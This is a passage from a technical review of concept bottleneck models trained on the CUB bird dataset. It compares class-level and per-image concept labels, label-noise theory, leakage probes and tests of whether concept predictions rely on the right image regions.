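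[1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)] · η(x) + ρ₋(x).

If labels flip independently at a rate below one half, this probability is above ½ exactly when η(x) is, so the best yes-or-no decision stays the same. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property immunity in *Label Noise*. Class-dependent noise moves the cut-off away from ½, but a researcher who knows the two error rates can correct for that.

Class labels are an extreme form of instance-dependent noise. For photographs that are clearly of black terns, the class label is "present" whether the underparts are black or white, so ρ₊ is 0 and ρ₋ is 1. The bracket in the equation is then zero, so η(x) drops out and only the class label remains. Methods that recover η(x) by inverting the equation would have to divide by zero. Zhu, Zhang and Ren exclude this case by requiring ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every image. They explain that the noisy label must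 remain informative about the true one for each given x, not merely agree with it on average. Class labels agree with the true labels on average, but carry no further information about them once the species is clear.

Collecting more photographs with class labels doesn't solve this problem. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues measure how much a noisy label reveals at each x with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For yes-or-no labels it is

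max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 },

where η̃(x) is the probability of a "present" label. Suppose again that the image makes the species 95% certain, so η̃ is 0.95. For a tern with clearly black underparts, η might be 0.99, and the signal strength is 0.45 / 0.49, or about 0.92. For the pale tern, η might be 0.01. The ratio is negative, so the signal strength is zero.

They prove that if a share ε of images may have little or no signal, no training method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 for a yes-or-no label. Excess error is the error rate above that of the best possible classifier. If class labels were misleading for 10% of images, this lower limit would be 5%, however large the dataset. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate, so its guarantee is already close to the best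 possible. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) similarly finds a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

These are worst-case results that hold without further assumptions. An extra assumption could help. For example, if "black underparts" looks the same in every species, the belly detector can use correct labels from other species to recover information missing from the tern's label. A new loss function that uses only the class labels and makes no such assumption offers no comparable guarantee. For CUB, the obvious source of additional information is the image labels that the vote replaced.

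### The error bound of Koh and colleagues

Koh and colleagues sketched a theory of their own that includes noise in the concepts. Their aim was to understand why the CBM beat a standard network on the knee x-rays, and they chose a much simpler setting in which every relationship is linear. The input X has d normally distributed components, and the k concepts and the target are

C = XB + ε₁ and Y = Cb + ε₂.

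Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent normal noise with variances σ_C² (for each concept) and σ_Y². An independent CBM estimates B and b in two separate regressions, while a standard model predicts Y from X in one. The researchers compared the excess errors of the two models, here meaning the mean squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples goes to infinity,

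(excess error of the CBM) / (excess error of the standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 100 input components and no concept noise, the bound is 0.1, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. The bound rises to 0.55 if the concepts are as noisy as the target, and to 0.92 if they are ten times as noisy. Concept noise therefore reduces the CBM's advantage, but the bound never exceeds 1 as long as there are no more concepts than input components.

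ε₁ is a fresh random draw for each example and is unrelated to X, so it averages out and the estimate of B approaches the true value. Errors in class labels depend on what the image shows. Every pale tern, for example, gets the same wrong label, so these errors do not average out. A regression on such labels would approach the wrong B, and more data would only narrow the uncertainty around that value. It therefore does not follow that voting helps a CBM by reducing σ_C².

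The noise also means different things in the two cases. In the equations, ε₁ is real variation in the concepts that the input does not explain, not an error in recording them, because Y depends on C with ε₁ included. For the birds, the vote reverses this order by computing the concepts from the class, so they do not vary within a species.

Finally, the bound concerns errors in predicting the target, which on CUB is the species. A lookup model that recognises species very accurately would do very well on that measure while giving every pale tern incorrect concept labels.

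## Training the same models on class labels and on image labels

If training on class labels rewards species recognition, as the theory predicts, a network should have much higher concept accuracy when trained on class labels than on image labels. A researcher can test this by training the same architecture twice and changing only the concept labels.

### The results that made class labels standard

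In 2020, Koh and colleagues used class labels for birds and reported concept accuracy of about 97% and task accuracy of up to 80%. They took the high concept accuracy as a sign that the model's concepts were aligned with the true ones, and so expected interventions to work. They added in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can also score well if the validation data contain the same correlations. Class labels create such a correlation because every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, in both the training and test sets.

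They also tried to recover the concepts from the standard network, which was trained only to identify species, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a trained network's internal activations as input. The probe's concept error was 9.3%, three times that of the CBMs, and they concluded that training on concepts works better than recovering them afterwards. But the probe still matched 90.7% of the class labels, even though the network was trained without concept labels.

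### One architecture, two label sets

In 2026, Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM on the class labels, then trained both again on the image labels for the same 112 concepts. Both models used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 4,796 photographs for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,794 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, with each model scored on the kind of label it was trained on.

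| | CBM, class labels | CEM, class labels | CBM, image labels | CEM, image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 94.8% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Area under the curve | 89.4% | 90.2% | 64.0% | 66.6% |
| Task accuracy | 72.6% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 67.5% |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a photograph labelled with a concept gets a higher score for that concept than one not labelled with it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, however rare the concept is.

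With image labels, concept accuracy falls by about 15 percentage points in both models. Task accuracy falls by 14 points in the CBM but only 9 in the CEM, whose class predictor receives more than the concept scores. The table does not show why concept accuracy falls. The networks may have learned the concepts less well from noisy labels, or learned them equally well and scored lower because the test labels are noisy too.

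With class labels, both models score well above the 82% agreement between the two label sets. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the models predict typical concepts that the photograph does not show. The direction of the disagreements makes this less certain. In each photograph, the annotator alone marked about 13 concepts, and about seven appear only in the class labels. A model that left out the 13 and matched the annotator on everything else would get only the seven wrong when measured against the class labels. Its concept accuracy would be about 93.6%, even though it predicted no concept that the annotator had not recorded.

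To score above 93.6%, a model has to add concepts that the annotator did not record. The CBM and CEM score just above that, with about six errors per photograph, so they must add at least one or two such concepts and leave out at least seven that the annotator marked.

### How well a constant answer would score

Most concept labels are "absent", so a model that always answers "absent" already scores well. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes the same problem with a different, automatically labelled dataset, where models easily reach high concept accuracy despite poor AUC. Interpreting the CUB figures properly requires knowing what share of the labels are "present".

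This share can be estimated from two numbers that Koh and colleagues report for their CBMs, a concept error of about 3% and an F1 score of 0.92. The F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors),

where TP is the share of all pairs that the model correctly marks as present. Solving for TP gives about 18%. Adding the present concepts that the model missed, which are at most 3% of pairs, brings the total to about 20%. The same calculation for the linear probe, with an F1 score of 0.77 and an error of 9.3%, also gives about 20%. These are rough estimates, since the published F1 scores are averages.

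More than 10% of the labels can be "present" even though Koh and colleagues give an imbalance of 1 to 9, because that figure is an average of ratios, which rare concepts dominate. For example, two concepts with ratios of 1 to 1 and 1 to 17 have an average ratio of 1 to 9, yet 28% of their labels are "present".

Compared with the class labels, the image labels add the concepts that only the annotator marked (about 12% of pairs) and omit those that only the class label contains (about 6%), so they mark about 25% of pairs as present. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore score about 80% on class labels and 75% on image labels.

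The models trained on class labels make about three-quarters fewer errors than these constant answers, while those trained on image labels make only about a fifth fewer. The gap between the two label sets is therefore wider than it appears from the accuracies of 95% and 80%.

*Clarity* (2026) reports AUCs of 86% and 88% for attribute predictors trained on CUB's image labels, far above the 64–67% in the table. The set-ups differ, so the gap is hard to interpret, but part of it could come from how the AUC was calculated. If every score is first rounded to "present" or "absent", the AUC is the average of the share of present concepts that the model finds and the share of absent ones that it correctly rejects. A model that finds 40% of the present concepts and rejects 93% of the absent ones would have an AUC of about 66% and a concept accuracy of about 80%, close to the figures for the CEM. The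 same model's AUC could be much higher if it were calculated from the unrounded scores. The AUCs in the table are therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn from CUB's image labels.

### Scoring each model on the other label set

Saralajew and colleagues also scored each model on the labels that it was not trained on. The last two rows of this table are original calculations for comparison. (The matched scores differ slightly from those in the first table.)

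| Predictor | Trained on | Scored on class labels | Scored on image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Class labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CBM | Image labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM | Class labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CEM | Image labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| Always "absent" | – | about 80% | about 75% |
| The class labels themselves | – | 100% | about 82% |

Models trained on class labels score higher than models trained on image labels, whether they are tested on class labels or image labels. On image labels, this means they match the annotators slightly more often than models trained on the annotators' own labels. The paper argues for training on image labels because models trained that way reach 84% on class labels, while models trained on class labels reach only 81% on image labels. But these figures come from different tests, and the image-label test is harder because a single annotator's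 mistakes limit every model's score.

That result supports the argument for voting, which is that averaging removes noise. But copying the class labels would score 82% on the same test, so the result doesn't show that models trained on class labels identify an individual bird's features more accurately.

The cross-scores also give an estimate of what each model does when the two label sets disagree. Let a be a model's accuracy on the 82% of pairs where the labels agree, and let m be the share of the other 18% on which it matches the class label. On those pairs it matches the image label whenever it does not match the class label, so

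score on class labels = 0.82a + 0.18m,

score on image labels = 0.82a + 0.18(1 − m).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a. For the CEM trained on class labels, the difference is 13.7 points, which gives m ≈ 88%. This is how often the model's prediction matches the class label when the annotator and the class label disagree. The figure for the CBM is nearly the same. Both are close to what the theory predicts for a model that recognises the species, although in some of these matches the annotator will have been wrong.

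For the CEM trained on image labels, m is about 62%. This could mean that this model's predictions also match the species' typical concepts more often than the annotator's record, but a general tendency to predict "absent" would explain it equally well. Most disagreements are concepts that only the annotator marked, so always predicting "absent" would give an m of about 65%.

Saralajew and colleagues call the two label sets "substantially consistent" on the basis of the cross-scores, despite the structural mismatch they describe elsewhere, and add that results under the two are directly comparable. But the cross-scores are weak evidence of consistency, because always predicting "absent" would score within about four points of the 84% and six points of the 81%. Comparing the labels directly is a better test. With 20% and 25% of labels present, the agreement expected by chance is about 65%.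 The labels actually agree 82% of the time, which is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The annotator marked about 68% of the concepts that the class labels mark as present in a photograph, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The class labels include only about 54% of the concepts that the annotator marked. The two sets of labels are clearly related, but the class labels omit too many concepts to be a good substitute for the annotator's, and a concept accuracy of 95% on one set is not comparable with 80% on the other.

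### How well the image labels identify the species

Saralajew and colleagues then removed the image network and trained classifiers to name the species from the annotator's 112 labels for each photograph. Logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees gave similar results. The neural network was the best, with a task accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Keeping only the annotators' definite judgements made the accuracy much worse, because it discarded more useful information than noise.

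They call the 37.5% a concept-only reference. It is far below the task accuracy of the CBM and CEM, which reach 58% and 68% when trained on image labels and 73% and 77% when trained on class labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treated the same 112 concepts as a complete set for identifying the species, which is reasonable for class labels but isn't true of the image labels.

Saralajew and colleagues avoid calling 37.5% a ceiling. A model need not repeat the errors in the labels, and a concept score can express visual detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as how yellow a wing is.

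Reference accuracy can be low because a good concept list was recorded noisily, or because the list contains too little information. Suppose two species differ in five concepts, and each concept's label matches the species' typical value 82% of the time, independently of the others. Choosing the species that matches more of the five labels is right about 96% of the time. With ten such close relatives and independent comparisons, the right species beats all ten only about 64% of the time. Perfectly recorded concepts would identify a bird's species every time.

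A trained concept predictor can also be less noisy than the annotators it learned from, because its best score averages over many of their labels. Rounding that score to "present" or "absent" gives the most common answer for similar pictures, which filters out one annotator's mistake. Concept predictions without leakage could therefore identify species more accurately than the annotators' labels do, so an accuracy above 37.5% does not prove leakage.

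### Leakage probes

To find out where the additional accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from different parts of each model. One probe received the concept scores, a second received the scores rounded to "present" or "absent", and a third, for the CEM only, received the internal concept vectors.

| Task accuracy | CBM, class labels | CEM, class labels | CBM, image labels | CEM, image labels |
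|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own class predictor | 72.6% | 76.9% | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Probe on concept scores | 69.0% | 69.7% | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| Probe on rounded scores | 68.5% | 69.5% | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| Probe on internal vectors | – | 75.0% | – | 68.6% |

The CEM has the clearest leakage. When it is trained on image labels, its class predictor is 15 points more accurate than a probe on its concept scores, and a probe on its vectors recovers the whole difference. The vectors therefore contain species information that a user can't see in the scores. A user who sees only "present" or "absent" for each concept gets even less information. These binary predictions identify the species 38.8% of the time, about as well as the annotators' labels do, while the model is right 67.5% of the time.

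The CBM's gaps are smaller, at 3.6 points with class labels and 1.0 with image labels, but harder to interpret because a CBM has no hidden vectors to use. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may arise because the class predictor was trained together with the image network, while the probe was fitted afterwards.

The concept scores can also contain species information. With image labels, rounding the CBM's scores lowers probe accuracy by 5 points, so some of the information is in the exact values. A probe on the rounded scores still reaches 52% accuracy, well above the 37.5% reference. Averaging over annotators could produce this result without any leakage, but joint training could also produce it by favoring concept scores that identify the species.

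Saralajew and colleagues showed the second effect in a different model, which computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. When that model was trained on class labels, adding the class loss raised the probe's accuracy in identifying species from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. One could separate the two explanations for the CBM by training the same ResNet-18 on image labels with the concept loss alone and probing its scores.

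Concept labels that depend on the class can teach a model the class even if the concept names are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) tested this with VLG-CBM, a method in which a language model proposes concepts for each class and an object detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which it was assigned. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, and the model nearly matched an ordinary network's accuracy of about 77% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector check every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

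VLG-CBM is a more extreme case than the voted CUB labels because a concept can belong to a single class, which makes learning the concept almost the same as learning the class. Each of the 112 CUB concepts is present in at least ten species, so no single concept identifies the species, though the full concept vector can.

### Weighting image labels by certainty

When Saralajew and colleagues trained the small-patch model on image labels, they multiplied the cross-entropy loss on each label by a weight that depends on the annotator's certainty. The weight is 0.1 if the annotator could not observe the concept, 0.4 for a guess, 0.75 for "probably" and 1 for a definite judgement.

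The earlier example of black legs that are visible in 24 of 60 photographs shows what this can do. Suppose that the annotators of the other 36 recorded "absent" with the lowest certainty. If the network can tell only which species it is looking at, its best unweighted score for "black leg" is 24/60, or 40%. With the weights it is

24 / (24 + 36 × 0.1) ≈ 87%,

so the hidden legs no longer outvote the visible ones.

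Weighting also changes what the score means for a bird whose legs are out of sight. A wrong answer there adds little to the training loss, so the network can carry over what it learned from visible legs and predict "black leg" for a bird that is sitting on its legs. That is probably true of the bird, but Saralajew and colleagues want concepts to describe what is visible in the photograph. The weights also don't correct for annotators who are certain but wrong.

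It is unclear whether certainty weighting helps in practice. The small-patch model trained on weighted image labels had an AUC of 70%, higher than the CBM or CEM trained on image labels, but its concept accuracy was 74.8%, no better than always answering "absent". It also differs from the CBM and CEM in its image network, cropping and training, and Saralajew and colleagues report no unweighted version for comparison. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* uses CUB's certainty scores to decide where to add artificial errors, so it does not test the weights either.

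### The case for each label set

The 2026 comparison supports Shin and colleagues' view that voting improves overall performance. Class labels did better on every accuracy measure, including agreement with the annotators, so they are the better choice for someone who mainly wants the species name. Shin and colleagues also warn that voting may be unfair to minorities within a class, which an overall average hides. If a tenth of a species' birds are pale, a model can get all their colours wrong and lose very little concept accuracy.

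Image labels are in principle the better choice if a concept score is supposed to describe the bird in the picture, because only they distinguish a pale tern from a dark one. Saralajew and colleagues also found that the small-patch model located concepts in more sensible places when they trained it on image labels. The weakness of image labels on CUB is their quality.

Better image labels might remove much of the loss of accuracy. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs on 10,000 computer-generated images of three-card poker hands. The concepts were the individual cards, and the classes were types of hand, such as a pair or a flush. Every label was correct for its image. Concept accuracy was 99.9% when hands of the same type could contain different cards, and 99.99% when each type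 always contained the same three. Variation within a class therefore barely reduced concept accuracy, although printed cards are far easier to recognise than the tail shape of a distant bird.

Furby and colleagues also used CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays whose training labels come automatically from radiology reports. Concept accuracy was 75% with image labels and only 58% to 64% in three versions of the dataset with class labels, the reverse of the result on CUB. Those versions had at most 44,974 images, compared with more than 223,000 in the original training set, so the type of label may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. Still, the result suggests that class labels may not raise concept accuracy on every dataset.

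For CUB, a compromise would be to vote only among photographs of the same species, sex and plumage. This would still remove many individual mistakes, and juvenile black terns would get their own label for white underparts. But someone would first have to record the sex and plumage of the bird in each photograph, and some groups would be too small for a reliable vote.

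## Tests of which part of the image a concept prediction uses

A model can predict "black wing" correctly by examining the wing, or by recognising the species from its head and predicting the wing that species usually has. Concept accuracy on a typical bird is the same either way, but only the first method gives a *grounded* concept score, meaning one that depends on the part of the image where a person would look for the concept. High concept accuracy on CUB is especially weak evidence of grounding, because the best predictor of class-level concept labels needs to identify only the species. Researchers have therefore tested grounding by tracing which pixels a score depends on, or by changing pixels and checking whether the score changes.

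### Saliency maps

The earliest tests used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made these maps for CBMs trained on CUB's class labels. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. Joint and independent training gave similar maps, so the class loss can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that concepts with similar scores often have similar maps, such as brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill in a joint model.

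This evidence comes from a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to CBMs. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a score. For each photograph that has a given concept, they find the peak of the concept's map, draw a fixed-size box around it, and check whether the box contains the right body part. The score is the share of photographs that pass, averaged over concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts in standard CBMs fail this test across eight image networks.

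Huang and colleagues also give an example that combines a map with an edit to the image. A CBM gave one bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead, and the map peaked on the bird's underparts. When the researchers removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

They blame average pooling, which averages the network's features over all positions in the image before any concept is predicted. Pooling discards location, so evidence from the belly can easily affect a prediction about the forehead. But a predictor could still rely on a feature that responds only to grey foreheads, so pooling permits the use of the wrong evidence but does not encourage it. The encouragement comes from class labels. Huang and colleagues report that a model that scores separate regions of the image did much better on their test, even without location labels in training, so architecture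 matters as well.

### Locating concepts with small patches

Saralajew and colleagues avoid saliency maps by using the small-patch model from the previous section. Each of its features depends on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 2% of the image. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the concept and uses the best match as the concept score, so the researchers know exactly which patch produced each score. They never give the model the locations of the body parts.

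They then measure the distance from the centre of that patch to the point that CUB's annotators marked for the body part. Their measure, the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), counts the patches that are close enough:

PCK@0.15 = (number of pairs with distance < 0.15 × 224 pixels) / (number of pairs tested).

The limit is about 34 pixels. The test includes an image–concept pair only if the concept is present, the annotator was fairly certain, the part is visible and the model predicts the concept. It excludes size, overall shape and primary colour because they have no single location. The table gives the results for the same architecture trained on each label set.

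| Part that the concept describes | Class labels | Image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All tested pairs | 42% | 48% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a patch chosen at random would pass roughly that often. The pass rates for tails and legs are not clearly above this level with either label set.

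When trained on class labels, the small-patch model predicts body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Class labels give every image of a species the same belly colour, so the most useful patch for predicting that colour is the one that best identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues argue that in birds this is usually the head. The small-patch model can use the head, unlike the belly-only network in the theory section. Image labels make the head less useful because identifying the species is not enough to predict a belly label that varies within it.

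The 80% for head concepts is less impressive than it looks, because a model that used only evidence from the head would score well on these concepts even if it did not distinguish the crown from the bill. The fall to 59% under image labels therefore does not necessarily mean worse grounding.

A stricter test by Saralajew and colleagues takes pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a black crown and a black belly, and checks whether the chosen patch is closer to the correct part than to the other one. The model passes 51.9% of the time under class labels and only slightly more often, 56.9%, under image labels, where chance is 50%. Always choosing the head would also give about 50% on a pair like crown and belly, because it would pass only for the crown.

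The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the labels, but other things also changed. With image labels, the researchers also weighted the training loss by annotator certainty, so the model learned mainly from photographs in which the part was visible. That could itself improve localisation. The two models were also tested on different sets of pairs, about 68,000 and 77,000, partly because a pair counted only if the model predicted the concept. These differences could explain some of the six-point overall gain, but probably not the whole rise on body concepts, from 18% to 46%.

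### Shrinking the patches

Saralajew and colleagues also varied the size of each feature's receptive field, the part of the image it depends on. They trained four networks on class labels with only the concept loss, then fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores.

| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72% |
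| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 83.2% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 74.0% | 16% |

They conclude that most of the class information in ResNet-50's concept scores comes from outside any local patch. They acknowledge that replacing ResNet-50 changes more than the receptive field, but the three small-patch networks are more similar to each other, and the probe's accuracy keeps falling from one to the next.

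Lower probe accuracy does not by itself mean better grounding. If a model matched every class-level concept label, the probe could identify the species whether or not the model used the right parts of the image. The smaller networks are also worse at predicting concepts. At 9 pixels, concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% that a model would get by always predicting "absent". The lower probe accuracy is therefore partly due to worse concept prediction, as expected when a patch is too small to show the shape of a wing.

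Saralajew and colleagues also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% accuracy of classifiers that name the species from the annotators' own labels. But the 43% comes from a model trained on class labels, and with image labels the same model's probe reaches only 25%. The 33-pixel model is the one that uses the head to predict the belly, so a small receptive field limits how much of the image a score can use but doesn't ensure that the score uses the right part.

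### Blurring the relevant part

Occlusion tests work on any architecture. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random areas and unrelated body parts. They tested a CEM and the small-patch model, both trained on class labels. The last two columns are calculated from the differences they report.

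| Model | Range of scores | Drop, relevant part blurred | Drop, unrelated part blurred | Drop, random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Small-patch model | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |

The CEM's drop of 0.034 understates the change, because a small change in a probability near 1 can correspond to a larger change in the raw score. For example, if a probability falls from 0.99 to 0.956, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The comparison with unrelated parts is more informative. Blurring the wing lowers the score for a wing concept hardly more than blurring some other part does.

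Blurring the relevant part also changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of tests. Blurring can change the CEM's concept vectors, and therefore the predicted species, while leaving the scores almost unchanged, so a user who reads only the scores would not find out why the prediction changed.

The small-patch model responds much more strongly, but mostly to the head. Its score fell by 0.755 on average when the relevant part was on the head and by 0.135 when it was elsewhere.

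Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the drops across the two models, which use different image networks, cropping and score scales. The number of pairs tested also differs, with about 26,000 for the CEM and 69,000 for the small-patch model. Comparisons within a row are safer. A score that stays high is correct if "black wing" describes the bird rather than the photograph, and training the CEM on class labels rewards such a score. The test shows that the score is a poor description of what is visible in the photograph, which matters to users who rely on it for that.

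Other researchers have found similar insensitivity. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that masking parts of CUB images changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points for both a CEM and a probabilistic CBM. Whether the mask covered the relevant region or an irrelevant one made little difference.

### Birds with one attribute changed

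A substitution test replaces evidence in the image with evidence for something else, rather than only removing it as an occlusion test does. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The images cover 768 combinations of 33 CUB species and 32 new attributes, with 50 images per combination.

When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, an image generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures together from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar and gradually let them separate, so that the blue jay got the yellow crown. They then used a vision-language model to check for the new attribute and kept only the 10% of images with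 its most confident correct answers. Volunteers checked a sample, and the researchers dropped attributes that were wrong too often.

Bader and colleagues measured how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped predicting the old one. They could do this for the 17 new attributes that are among the usual 112 concepts.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped | Concept accuracy on CUB |
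|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Class | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | Class | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | Class | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| CEM | Class | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| CBM, independent | Image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| CBM, joint | Image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The CEM has the highest detection rate, 45.7%, but its concept accuracy on CUB is only 81.3%. The CBMs with accuracies near 97% detect the new attribute 34% to 41% of the time. Bader and colleagues stress that every model is below the 50% expected by chance, but 50% is the right baseline only for a model that answers "present" half the time, and CUB's class labels are "present" for only about a fifth of pairs. The model with one network per concept is biased towards "absent". It drops every old attribute and detects almost no new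 ones, yet it still scores 79.4% on CUB.

Adding the two SUB percentages roughly corrects for this bias. A model that answered "present" 30% of the time regardless of the image would detect 30% of new attributes and drop 70% of old ones, for a total of 100. The totals are 92 and 88 for the CBMs trained on class labels, and 106 and 94 for those trained on image labels. The CEM reaches 133 and people reach 191. Image labels therefore help a little, even though they lower the detection rate. However, the CBMs trained on them still barely distinguish the new attribute from the old one.

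Bader and colleagues also trained CBMs on soft labels, which use annotator confidence in place of zeros and ones. These models detected the new attribute only 6% to 13% of the time and dropped the old one at least 91% of the time, probably because many soft labels are below 0.5, so the models rarely predict that a concept is present. One of these results is attributed to class labels in the paper's text and to image labels in its table, but this makes little difference because the two kinds of soft-label model behave so similarly.

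The researchers take the results as strong evidence that CBMs infer concepts from the predicted class. In their opening example, a CBM gives a blue jay with a yellow crown the same concept vector as an ordinary blue jay. If that were typical, a CBM would almost never detect a new attribute or drop an old one, and its total would be close to zero. The actual totals are near 100, which suggests that the example isn't typical. The altered bird may resemble a different species, whose concepts the model then predicts, or the artificial image may make the model's predictions unreliable.

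The second possibility is hard to rule out, because Bader and colleagues report no concept accuracy for synthetic birds without a changed attribute. They chose the 33 species because an ordinary bird classifier correctly identified all 20 unaltered synthetic images of each, so the generator reproduces at least the features that this classifier needs. But volunteers found the original species recognisable in more than half of the altered images for only 27 of the 33 species, so more than one attribute probably changed in many images.

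People scored 94%, which shows that the new attributes are visible, but they had an easier task. They chose one option from a list, such as the possible crown colours, while a CBM gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each option. The CBMs also had poor labels to learn from, since Bader and colleagues found that only 57.5% of CUB's image labels for the 17 attributes agree with the class labels.

Some of the difficulty is unrelated to CUB's labels. The researchers tested CLIP and five similar models, which learn from images paired with text and were not trained on the class labels. When choosing from a list, these models picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. They still picked the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time.

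### Swapping concept predictors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion about CUB, using a test that does not involve image regions. They trained five joint CBMs from different random starting points, then combined the concept predictor of one with the class predictor of another. If a concept predictor and class predictor trained together had used the "black wing" score to encode something else, a class predictor from another model would interpret that score incorrectly.

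On CUB, average task accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The researchers also ran the test on images of simple coloured shapes to check that swapping can expose a private code. With a very low weight on the concept loss, matched pairs classified 99.6% of these images correctly and swapped pairs only 20.5%. The predicted concepts agreed with the true ones about half the time, no better than chance. With full weight on the concept loss, swapping did not reduce accuracy.

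The CUB result is good evidence that the five models use the same code, but it is not evidence that the "black wing" prediction depends on the wing. Five models that each recognised the species and copied its class labels would also be interchangeable. The concept predictors match the class labels on 95.7% of pairs. The study treats those labels as the truth, so it counts predictions of a species' typical concepts as correct.

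One of the study's examples looks more like species recognition than independent concept detection. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-dark bird, the five models gave "grey leg" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. For an "all-purpose" bill shape, the same models gave 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. The two scores rise and fall together across the models, even though legs and bills are separate parts. One would expect this if some of the models had recognised an ani and others a similar species. The combined prediction was a shiny cowbird. A single photograph can't establish how common this is, but one could check whether disagreements about unrelated parts coincide across the whole test set.

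### What is due to the labels and what to the model

Most of these studies use only class-level concept labels on CUB, so they can't show that the labels cause the poor grounding. The localisation test and SUB do vary the labels. Furby and colleagues also varied them in experiments with playing cards and chest x-rays, and used saliency maps to compare the results.

When the network was trained on card images with image labels, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card of the three pictured. With class labels, the share was much lower for most concepts. Every label in both versions was true of its image, so wrong labels can't explain the difference. In the class-label version, the two and four of hearts appeared only in the same hand, so the labels gave the network no way to distinguish them. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, alongside different cards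 in each, and the network located it correctly.

Class labels can therefore harm grounding even when they are accurate, because they make concepts occur in fixed combinations. CUB is a milder case than the cards, since every concept occurs in at least ten species and usually with varying combinations of other concepts. The card comparison also changed more than the labels, because the class-label version had only 11 different cards and six fixed hands.

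The x-ray results are more mixed. With class labels, the maps for all the concepts in an image highlighted much the same areas, while with image labels each concept had a distinct map. Furby and colleagues then compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. With image labels, more of the relevance fell inside the outline for some findings, such as consolidation, but class labels did better for lung opacity. No concept had as much as 40% of its relevance inside the outline.

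Other evidence points to causes besides class labels. Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs with a single concept on the knee x-rays, where each image has its own concept labels. The jointly trained models predicted arthritis severity with a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, while predictions from the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The concept score must have contained information about severity that the concept itself did not. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, so joint training was responsible in this case.

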